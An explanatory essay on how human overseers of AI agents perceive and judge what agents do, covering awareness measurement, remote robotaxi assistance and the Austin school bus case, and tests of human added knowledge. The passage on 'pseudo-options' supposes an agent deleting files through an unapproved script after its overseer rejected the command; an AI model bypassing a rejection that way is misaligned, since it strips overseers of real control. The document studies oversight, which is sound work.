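# Situational awareness of human overseers of AI agents

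## What an overseer needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. Some agents write and run code, some operate a computer through its screen, and some drive cars. An overseer is a person who monitors an agent and may approve, correct or stop what it does. How well overseers do this depends in good part on their situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The concept developed in aviation and has since spread to nuclear control rooms, hospitals and road traffic.

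Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space. A few minutes later, the agent asks her to approve or reject a command that would delete a directory named "old-data". The agent has access to her laptop, a test server and the production server that customers use, but the request does not show which of the three would run the command.

The agent behind the approval box runs in a simple loop. A program gives a language model the agent's context, which is everything the agent can use to choose its next step: the instructions, the observations so far (command output, file contents, screenshots) and any saved notes. The model returns a next step, such as a command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, until the task ends or someone stops it. On long tasks the context outgrows what the model can take in, and many systems then replace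 the older part with a summary (compaction). The approval box shows only the next step. The name of the machine may well be in the context, in output from thirty steps earlier that the developer has not read. She may also know something that is missing from the context, such as that the production server holds the only copy of last year's orders.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

Most of the field uses a definition of situational awareness by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley. Her 1988 wording, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, divides awareness into three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, "the comprehension of their meaning" and "the projection of their status in the near future".

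The developer perceives a command and a directory name but not the name of the machine, which undermines the other two levels of situational awareness, comprehension and projection. Comprehension would mean knowing whether the deletion clears out stale copies on a laptop or destroys customer records. Projection would mean knowing what happens next, for instance that a nightly job will look for those files at two in the morning and crash, or that the agent will move on to the next directory.

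The levels can also fail one at a time. If the box showed the machine's name as "srv-14", she might read it correctly and still not know that srv-14 is the production server. Or she might know that but not know about the nightly job.

According to the National Academies, people who oversee AI systems need to be aware of the system's performance and status, now and in the near future, and of the information the system has. An overseer who doesn't know what is in an agent's context may mistake a sensible command for a reckless one, or fail to notice that a sensible-looking command rests on a wrong file listing. The National Academies committee expected that people and AI systems would often have different information, because they draw on very different sensors and input sources.

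AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. From here on, the term means the human overseer's awareness.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, collects criticisms of the three levels. Critics say that the concept of situation awareness has unclear boundaries and that the levels oversimplify processes that overlap. A rival model describes a cycle in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find changes their expectations. This model fits the developer's case rather well, because if she believes that the agent is working on the test server, she has no reason to look for the machine's name.

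Charles Billings made a sharper objection in 1995, in Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He argued that deficient awareness does not cause accidents, because it is an abstraction. The causes are things like diverted attention, missing data, or too little time. This seems right. An incident report that blames the developer's "lack of awareness" doesn't explain the incident until it adds that the box left out the machine's name.

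### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed with fighter pilots. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, and asks the person questions about the situation at all three levels, then checks the answers against the truth. The experimenter might ask the developer which machine will run the command, what is in the directory, and what the agent will do next if the developer approves. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions cover only what matters for the person's awareness and have answers that are clearly right or wrong. Writing them requires a detailed analysis of the task, and they rarely transfer to another task.

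The easier method is to ask people how aware they were. In the most common version, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves on a scale after the task.

Moens and colleagues report that some studies found moderate correlations between SART and question-based scores, but most found no significant correlation. This is probably because self-ratings also rise with confidence and workload, and people who did well on the task tend to rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. In one study that scored the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in those answers separately, SART ratings rose with confidence but fell as accuracy rose.

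People also cannot report gaps they do not know about. A developer who has forgotten that the agent can reach the production server would still give her own awareness the highest rating.

SAGAT's freezes, or the expectation of them, may change how people behave. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of those missions had one. Performance did not differ significantly between the conditions, though six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect. One review counted eleven later studies, none of which found that SAGAT harmed performance, but Moens and colleagues also cite reviews that call the method intrusive. SAGAT is also hard to use outside a simulator, since nobody can freeze real traffic, but it is easier to use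 with a coding agent, which can be paused.

The main argument for SAGAT is its sensitivity, the share of studies in which it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. That share was 85.5% across 152 studies and 94% across the 64 that applied the method as Endsley intended. A method that questions people while the task keeps running reached 64%. But this comparison assumes that the predictions were correct. If theory wrongly predicted a difference, a measure that correctly found none would count as a failure.

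The National Academies cite a synthesis by Endsley with 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that her 2019 synthesis selected results by statistical significance, which inflates the apparent effect. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate association between awareness and performance. That is about what one should expect, since the developer can approve an action without understanding it and be lucky, or understand it fully and click the wrong button.

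### Local and remote overseers

It would be unfair to judge the developer by what an all-knowing observer would see. Richard Pew, also writing in the volume by Garland and Endsley, separated three standards. Ideal awareness is what experts, working at leisure or after the event, would say the situation required. Obtainable awareness is the part of it that a person could get from the information at hand. Actual awareness is what the person has. Training or a clearer display may help when actual awareness falls short of what was obtainable. When even obtainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the information was not available to the person. The developer, however careful, cannot find a machine name that the interface does not show. Such information is often missing because a designer did not think that anyone would need it.

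Obtainable awareness is also the best way to distinguish local overseers from remote ones. A local overseer has first-hand knowledge of the setting in which the agent acts, from being there or from owning the task, files or case. They can go and look, ask a colleague or remember what happened last month. A remote overseer knows the setting only through a link, log or report, so their awareness is limited to what that channel conveys.

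An overseer's physical distance from an agent matters less than which parts of the setting they know first-hand. Suppose the developer works from home and the agent runs in a data centre in another country. She can learn the machine's state only through a terminal window, but she knows first-hand why she wanted the disk space and which files her team still needs. An engineer standing next to the server might know everything about the hardware but not whether anyone will miss "old-data".

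Users are usually at the local end of the scale, at least for the task. They know what they meant by their instructions, while the agent has to infer it. But they may know very little about the machine.

People within a deploying organisation, the company or agency that puts an agent to work, know different things. A hospital's radiologist knows the patient, while its compliance officer knows the rules and sees the patient as a row in a report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places such people in separate layers of oversight. Some check single outputs in real time. Others look for patterns over days or weeks and may have the system retrained, or enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's account, these are roles, and one person can be both user and overseer.

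Developers of AI systems are at the remote end. (The woman with the disk-space problem is a software developer, but in this scheme she is a user.) The company that built the model may know better than anyone how the model tends to fail, since it can study thousands of tasks together, but it has no first-hand knowledge of which of her machines holds the orders.

European law does not follow this scale. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 specialist seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a summary of the law by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act mainly leaves the developer to determine suitable oversight measures. The deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Private end-users have no duty to oversee anything. The developer,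 who is furthest from the setting where the system is used, therefore shapes much of what the overseer will be able to see, while private end-users, who may know the task best, have no formal role.

### Awareness is one condition of four

Even if the box showed the machine's name, the contents of the directory and the jobs that depend on it, the developer's oversight might not be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues uses the same four conditions.

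Situational awareness helps an overseer meet the condition of epistemic access, which means having sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist, and what each would lead to. According to Gaube and colleagues, people who monitor AI systems need the relevant cues to be available, and they have to notice those cues and interpret them correctly. The original box did not make the relevant cues available.

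The overseer's knowledge need not be perfect. If the developer notices that the machine's name is missing, she knows enough to reject the command and ask. On this reading, the dangerous overseer is the one who is ignorant and doesn't realise it, and self-ratings miss that person. But rejecting every unclear command reduces the work an agent saves, especially if it stops every few minutes for an answer it could have supplied itself.

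Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. The developer's option to reject an action would be a pseudo-option if the agent could then delete the same files with a script that needed no approval. Even if she understood the whole situation, her rejection would not prevent the deletion.

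She also needs self-control, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Lack of sleep and boredom both undermine this. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Monotony can also reduce awareness through the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a process they no longer carry out lose awareness and skill. But self-control can fail even when awareness doesn't. On the eightieth approval of the afternoon, the developer may have every fact in front of her and still press the button out of habit.

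Fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, are the hardest condition to design for. Other duties can conflict with that aim. If the developer must ship a release tonight and the full disk is blocking it, she has a reason unrelated to safety for approving. Sterz and colleagues argue that accountability may make people more attentive, but that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent ill will.

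All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. That makes the account flexible but hard to test. The conditions are also not independent in practice. In a study involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Participants rated their own knowledge, which has the weaknesses described above, so the result does not show that those without a choice knew less. It does suggest that taking away people's power changes how they see their own knowledge.

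The same account determines who is to blame, at least morally. Sterz and colleagues hold a person responsible for an outcome if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. A developer who approved the deletion lacked epistemic access if she had no way to learn which machine would run it and no reason to suspect that this mattered. The people who designed the box may well meet all three conditions.

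## What a remote overseer can judge: the case of robotaxi assistance

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a driver. When it meets something its software cannot interpret, it can put a question to a person in an office hundreds of miles away, a service that the industry calls remote assistance. The agent here is the automated driving system, meaning the sensors and software that drive the car. The person who answers is a remote overseer in almost pure form, since everything she learns about the street comes through the vehicle's data link. (Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls these people "agents". They are "assistants" here, to keep them apart from the AI.)

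*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who carries out the manoeuvre. In remote assistance, the automated system drives and a person only supports it, while in remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. The distinction matters when applying the evidence to robotaxis, because most experiments test remote driving but most robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

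Assistants are also unusual overseers because they see only the situations in which the driving system requests help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond to these requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. If the system is wrong but confident, it does not request help, so no one in the office learns of the mistake.

### From question to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described Waymo's process in a letter to him dated 17 February.

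When a robotaxi meets an ambiguous situation, its system sends a request for remote assistance, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. It keeps working on the problem while it waits, and McNamara writes that the system resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Requests range from simple checks, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether the interior is clean, to finding a path around an obstacle. The system sends each request to an available assistant certified for that type. The vehicle has already classified the problem by the time the assistant sees it. A person sitting in the car might notice a child running towards the road and mention it unprompted, but an assistant answering a yes-or-no question about a bus will mostly look at the bus.

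*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains why working remotely weakens even perception, the lowest level of situational awareness. Sensors capture the scene, a network transmits it to the office and an interface displays it, so the operator sees it indirectly and with a delay. The paper cites work from 2001 in which remote observers who relied on video had trouble orienting themselves and identifying objects. Remote operators also lose bodily cues. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* gives the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed as examples of things that drivers feel, though these matter less when the car has stopped.

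Companies differ in how much they disclose about the remote assistant's screen. Zoox's letter to Markey states that its staff can see what the driving system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do. Waymo's letter links to demonstration videos, but its text does not describe the assistant's screen or how far back the assistant can look.

A remote assistant can easily miss what happened before a request. After handling one, Waymo's assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request from a different vehicle. Someone in the car would know how long it had been stopped and what had gone past in the meantime. The assistant has to work this out from what the display shows, in an exchange that typically lasts seconds.

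Delay is the loss that has received the most attention. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, collects the companies' figures for latency, the time information takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
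| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A car at 35 miles per hour travels about four metres during the 250-millisecond delay from the Philippines, and a little over two during the 150-millisecond delay from the US centres. The time a person needs to look and answer matters far more. McNamara gives the average time from request to answer only as "a matter of seconds". In five seconds the same car travels 78 metres, so an answer about moving traffic may be out of date when it arrives, whichever country it comes from, though an answer about a parked lorry will usually still apply.

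Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In an experiment by Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 20 people drove remotely with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds, and their performance held up until about 300. But remote drivers, unlike remote assistants, have to correct the steering continually. In its report, the senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

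People may also notice the effects of a delay without recognising the cause. *Operating in the Unknown* analyses ratings from experiments that included 114 simulator participants, some of whom drove with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency. Those who had not been told about the delay attributed its effects to their own alertness, the controls or their lack of practice. An overseer who makes this mistake has a poor picture of the scene and misunderstands why.

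Finally, the vehicle receives the answer and decides what to do with it. Once the vehicle proceeds, the assistant returns to the pool and may not see how the situation ended. This makes it harder for her to learn from a mistake, although team leads review sampled cases with assistants in monthly coaching.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

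Three cars then passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

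The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released this preliminary account on 3 March 2026 without giving a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. As of November 2026, the agency appears to have published no later findings.

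Neither the NTSB's account, nor Waymo's letter, nor the report by Markey's office describes what the assistant saw on her screen, and this is the most important missing fact. If the image was blurred or a passing car hid the stop arms, she may have had no way to answer correctly, and a better camera feed would help. If the lights and arms were in plain view, she misread them or pressed the wrong button, and a better feed would do very little to prevent either mistake.

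The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined whether this was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering. She also had to know which vehicle "this" referred to. The NTSB does not report whether she could have answered "I can't tell", which would have been the right response to a bad image. The question was also about a fact, although what mattered was whether the car should stay where it was. An assistant asked "May I pass this bus?" might have looked harder.

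Markey's office raises two other possibilities, that the connection was slow and that the assistant had no US driving licence. Neither looks likely on the facts published so far. According to the NTSB, the bus's arms were out when the car stopped for it and still out when the car left, so a 150-millisecond delay could not have made the signals look inactive. Only a frozen image or an extraordinarily bad connection could have done that. The Waymo assistants who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one worked in Michigan. There may be good reasons to object to overseas assistance, but the Austin event is weak evidence against it.

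The wrong answer may not have been the only cause, either. A month before the event, Waymo had filed a recall for a fault in its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes how, in certain circumstances, vehicles that had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The report does not attribute this to remote advice. All the affected vehicles had received new software by then, so the fault should not have played a part in January.

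Whether the new software worked is in dispute. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the regulator's filing, that "a majority" of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query, which is not a finding of fault, leaves open the possibility that the car would have set off too early even without the assistant's answer.

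### Whether the vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest claim, saying that even if its staff were working from outdated images or sound, the car would not follow advice that "conflicts with reality" or is unsafe. In Waymo's more cautious letter, McNamara writes that the system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate" and is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. He gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

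The senator's report argues that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances. It does, but it weakens some more than others. In the cyclist example, the assistant proposed a path, but the car had its own evidence that the path was not clear, so it did not need the assistant to locate the cyclist. In Austin, the car had asked about something it was apparently unsure of, so it may have had little evidence to contradict the answer.

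Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to 2%, and driving on looks reasonable. If the car had started out 99% sure that they were active, the same "No" would lower that only to 67%, and the car should stay put. So a car that weighs answers this way can overrule an assistant only if it was nearly certain before it asked. The numbers are invented, and Waymo's letter doesn't explain how its system weighs an answer, but any system that asks because it is unsure will have trouble overruling a wrong answer.

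The car arguably should have been nearly certain that the signals were active, since it had stopped for the bus in daylight with the bus's arms out. If the software had good evidence of active signals and the car drove on anyway, the check failed outright. If the evidence was weak, the check had too little evidence to work, and the companies' assurances are too broad. Both are possible, because the NTSB's account does not give the system's confidence.

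Even without knowing better than the assistant, the car could treat a wrong "No" as much worse than a wrong "Yes", since waiting behind a bus that has switched off its signals wastes a minute, while passing one that has not may kill a child. The vehicle could then ask a second assistant before it moved, or wait until the bus's arms had visibly folded in. Companies already use similar caution when there is no answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody responds to a request, Aurora's driverless truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A missing answer is easier to deal with than a wrong one because the vehicle can tell when no answer has arrived.

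### Experiments on awareness at a distance

People at a screen presumably know less about a street than people in the car. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, assumes that remote operators will "inevitably" have reduced awareness. There are surprisingly few measurements of how much awareness they lose.

*A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), one of the better comparisons, used a real car on a closed track in Delft, about 50 metres by 20. Each participant drove the car from inside, from a remote station with a moving platform that reproduced the car's motion, and from the same station without motion, in an order that varied between participants. They drove five laps in each condition at no more than 11 kilometres per hour, following a lane, avoiding obstacles, braking and crossing bumps.

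Remote driving was significantly worse than driving from inside the car, both in measured performance and in the drivers' experience. The moving platform brought no significant improvement, although the researchers had expected it to make remote driving more like driving from inside the car. This result counts against the idea that missing bodily sensation explains most of the gap, at least at the speed of a brisk jog. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), a summary from the German research centre that took part, notes that higher speeds have yet to be tested.

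The overall result doesn't show how much of the gap came from a loss of situational awareness, because the study counted awareness as only one part of driving experience, along with immersion, confidence and workload. A person may also understand the scene fully and still steer badly from a remote station. *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024) also compared real-life and remote driving.

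Evidence from real roads suggests that people can learn to make up for some of the loss. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote drivers with a safety driver in the car who could intervene. Safety drivers intervened significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 kilometres of experience. Harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems, and remote drivers found it hard to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists, a weakness in projection. More experienced drivers braked earlier and used visual aids to judge distances. But the fall in interventions could reflect better handling of the controls as much as better awareness.

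Other studies look only at remote viewers. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) had ten people watch eight driving videos from motorways, country roads and residential streets. Each time a video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Their descriptions show what people notice without being asked a specific question, whereas a robotaxi assistant is asked one. Because the study had no group in the vehicle, it cannot show what the video left out.

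Mutzenich's thesis tests whether a richer view helps. In one experiment, participants watched driving videos with or without a rear-view feed and with or without sound, then answered questions about the scene. They scored worse with the rear-view feed, which suggests that simply adding cameras might not have helped the assistant in Novi. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices with 360-degree video in a headset than with the same video on a screen. So how a display presents the scene can matter at least as much as how much of the scene it includes.

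The headset experiment is the closest of these to remote assistance, because its participants made decisions for an automated vehicle instead of steering it. But it compared only two remote views. None of these studies asked people in a stopped car and people at a screen the same question, of the kind a remote assistant answers, and scored both groups' answers against the truth. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would show how often a good remote observer gives the wrong answer about a school bus.

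### What distance makes easier

An assistant has training that a passenger or passer-by lacks. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request, after simulations that replay real recorded events, and requires them to recertify every six months. A mistake leads to immediate decertification and remedial training. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, visited one of the company's centres for several days in 2025 and, according to Waymo's letter, confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance. But an audit of procedures doesn't measure how often the assistants' answers are right. Waymo declined to give Markey details of incidents where assistance had contributed to a crash or near miss, citing confidentiality, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

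A central office can also compare many vehicles. One driver may meet a confusing school bus a few times a year, while Waymo told CBS News that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. The company logs every exchange between assistants and vehicles, so it could check whether a particular wording of a question leads to unusually many wrong answers. It can also change the software in its whole fleet, as it did with the 3,067 vehicles in the 2025 recall.

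But this works only for errors that someone has recognized. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a school bus's signals are off, and the car passes the bus without a crash, the company's records may show a success. In Austin, the school district reported the incidents, and its buses carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arms.

Distance should also protect an assistant from some of the pressure at the scene, since nobody is honking at her and she is in no physical danger. In a separate case in Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a pupil who had run into the road. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that remote assistance in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. A shaken passenger might not have managed to do either. The benefit of distance is plausible but unproven,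 since a single case doesn't show that people judge better from an office.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, and it measures their performance by correctness and handling time. An assistant who takes a second look at a bus may therefore score better on correctness but worse on handling time.

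## What local knowledge adds, and where it misleads

The assistant who answered the question about the Austin school bus knew only what the car sent her. Someone on the pavement could have seen the whole street. This might suggest that people on the spot should decide wherever possible, and the best-known argument for that view comes from economics.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against running an economy from one central plan. He accepted that experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but said that a plan also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty cargo steamers. Such knowledge is hard to send to a central planner because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality,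 and those differences may matter a great deal for a particular decision. It also goes out of date quickly. Hayek therefore wanted planners to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's argument is weaker for AI agents in one respect. He was thinking of planners who received statistics, whereas an agent can read emails, support tickets and meeting notes. An agent can therefore acquire much local knowledge, provided that someone has written it down.

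Hayek also thought that the man on the spot cannot decide well from knowledge of his surroundings alone. He needs to know how his choice fits into the wider economy, which he can learn from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing why. An overseer of an agent has no comparable signal. The developer who wants disk space may know exactly what is in "old-data" but not know that the same kind of command has gone wrong for dozens of other users this week.

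### What the records leave out

For judging an agent's work, the local knowledge that matters most concerns unrecorded facts, unstated purposes, local norms and recent changes.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of unrecorded facts with blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. A standard risk score for patients with bleeding in the gut leaves them out, and so may the patient's file if she has rarely seen a doctor, but a physician can ask her whether she takes them.

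Purposes are harder to recover from a record, because people rarely write down what seems obvious to them. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent would be authorised to make each of 106 changes to data in invented office tasks. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. In a real office, they could have asked the person who set the task. Outsiders also struggle to tell what a writer meant to express. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels of the emotions in online posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement scores ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

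Written rules may not make local norms clear to everyone who reads them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people read the same policy document and judged whether an agent had complied with it in 120 conversations. They agreed on only 65% at first. Agreement later rose to 74%, but mostly because both had started to answer "compliant" more often, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Someone who knows how a company applies its policy might settle some of these cases, but both judges worked for the same organisation, so sharing a workplace doesn't guarantee agreement.

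Recent changes often make an agent's work useless even when it is correct. On the code-sharing site GitHub, agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests. Maintainers rejected 188 of them because of the request itself, for example because it duplicated other work or added a feature that nobody wanted. One maintainer wrote that newer changes had superseded the agent's.

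But the agent could have found the newer changes in the project's history. A maintainer who catches such a mistake may have private information, or may only have read the available records more carefully than the agent did. A better agent could avoid careless reading, but it could not supply a fact that nobody had written down.

### Testing whether a person knows something extra

Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether a person adds information that the system's inputs lack. If the person has nothing to add, their judgement and the outcome are independent given those inputs, so the judgement should not predict the outcome among cases with identical inputs. If it does, the person is using something that is not in the inputs.

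Suppose a coding agent asks to delete 100 directories that look identical in its context, with the same size, file types and age. The developer objects to 40 of the deletions and approves the other 60. A later audit of all 100 directories shows that people still needed 20 of them.

| | Still needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer objected | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Developer approved | 6 | 54 | 60 |
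| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The agent can only assign each directory a 20% chance of being needed. But 35% of the directories the developer objected to were needed, compared with 10% of those she approved. If her objections were unrelated to which directories were needed, at least 14 of the 20 needed directories would fall among her 40 objections only about one time in 400. So she almost certainly knows something that is not in the agent's context.

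The developer is right only 68 times out of 100, while approving everything would be right 80 times. Removing her on the basis of accuracy alone could be a bad mistake, because some errors may do more harm than others. If keeping a useless directory counts as 1 unit of harm and deleting a needed one counts as 5, approving everything does 100 units of harm, refusing everything does 80, and following the developer does 56.

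Alur and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The inputs were the nine patient characteristics in the standard risk score. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient, and the outcome was whether the patient then needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of being sent home.

The researchers paired patients who had the same nine inputs and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients differed in both decision and outcome. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 would have made them better. If the physicians had used only the nine inputs, the two numbers should have been about equal.

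The physicians were still only 55% accurate overall, compared with 79% for the most accurate cut-off on the risk score. But that cut-off would have sent home 27% of the patients who had one of the bad outcomes, while the physicians sent home about 1%. A more cautious cut-off would have sent home only 2% of those patients and admitted fewer patients overall than the physicians did. The physicians had useful extra information, but it's far from clear that they used it well.

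The test shows that a person knows something extra, but not what they know. It also assumes that the person's decision does not affect the outcome, though admitting a patient may prevent the event that would have justified admission.

For agents, the main obstacle is that two contexts are almost never identical. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gets around this by treating cases as alike if no model from a chosen class can distinguish them. One could also compare requests that the agent rates as equally risky, but a positive result might then only show that the agent had overlooked something in its own context.

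Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that human judgement improved an algorithm's predictions on particular cases, even though the algorithm often did better on average. Those cases could be identified in advance, which can help in deciding where to ask for human help.

### Child-welfare screeners and radiologists

Two of the most informative field and experimental studies concern decision aids, which offer a score or prediction and take no action themselves.

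*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close them. A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen, which gave them a natural experiment covering 11,802 referrals.

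Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The findings supported their choices, since among the investigated families in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged in error. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this.

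The screeners had two sources of information when they caught these errors. They heard the call, and they could open the county's database, which still held the correct records. The study cannot separate the effects of the two, so it is unclear how much local knowledge helped. If the screeners relied mostly on the database, a reviewer in another city with the same access might have caught the same errors. The screeners had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

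*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) directly varied the information given to 227 professional radiologists as they read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI model, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had used. The researchers compared each reading with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

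Access to the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. This gain is small, and the method may slightly overstate it because the specialists had also seen the history.

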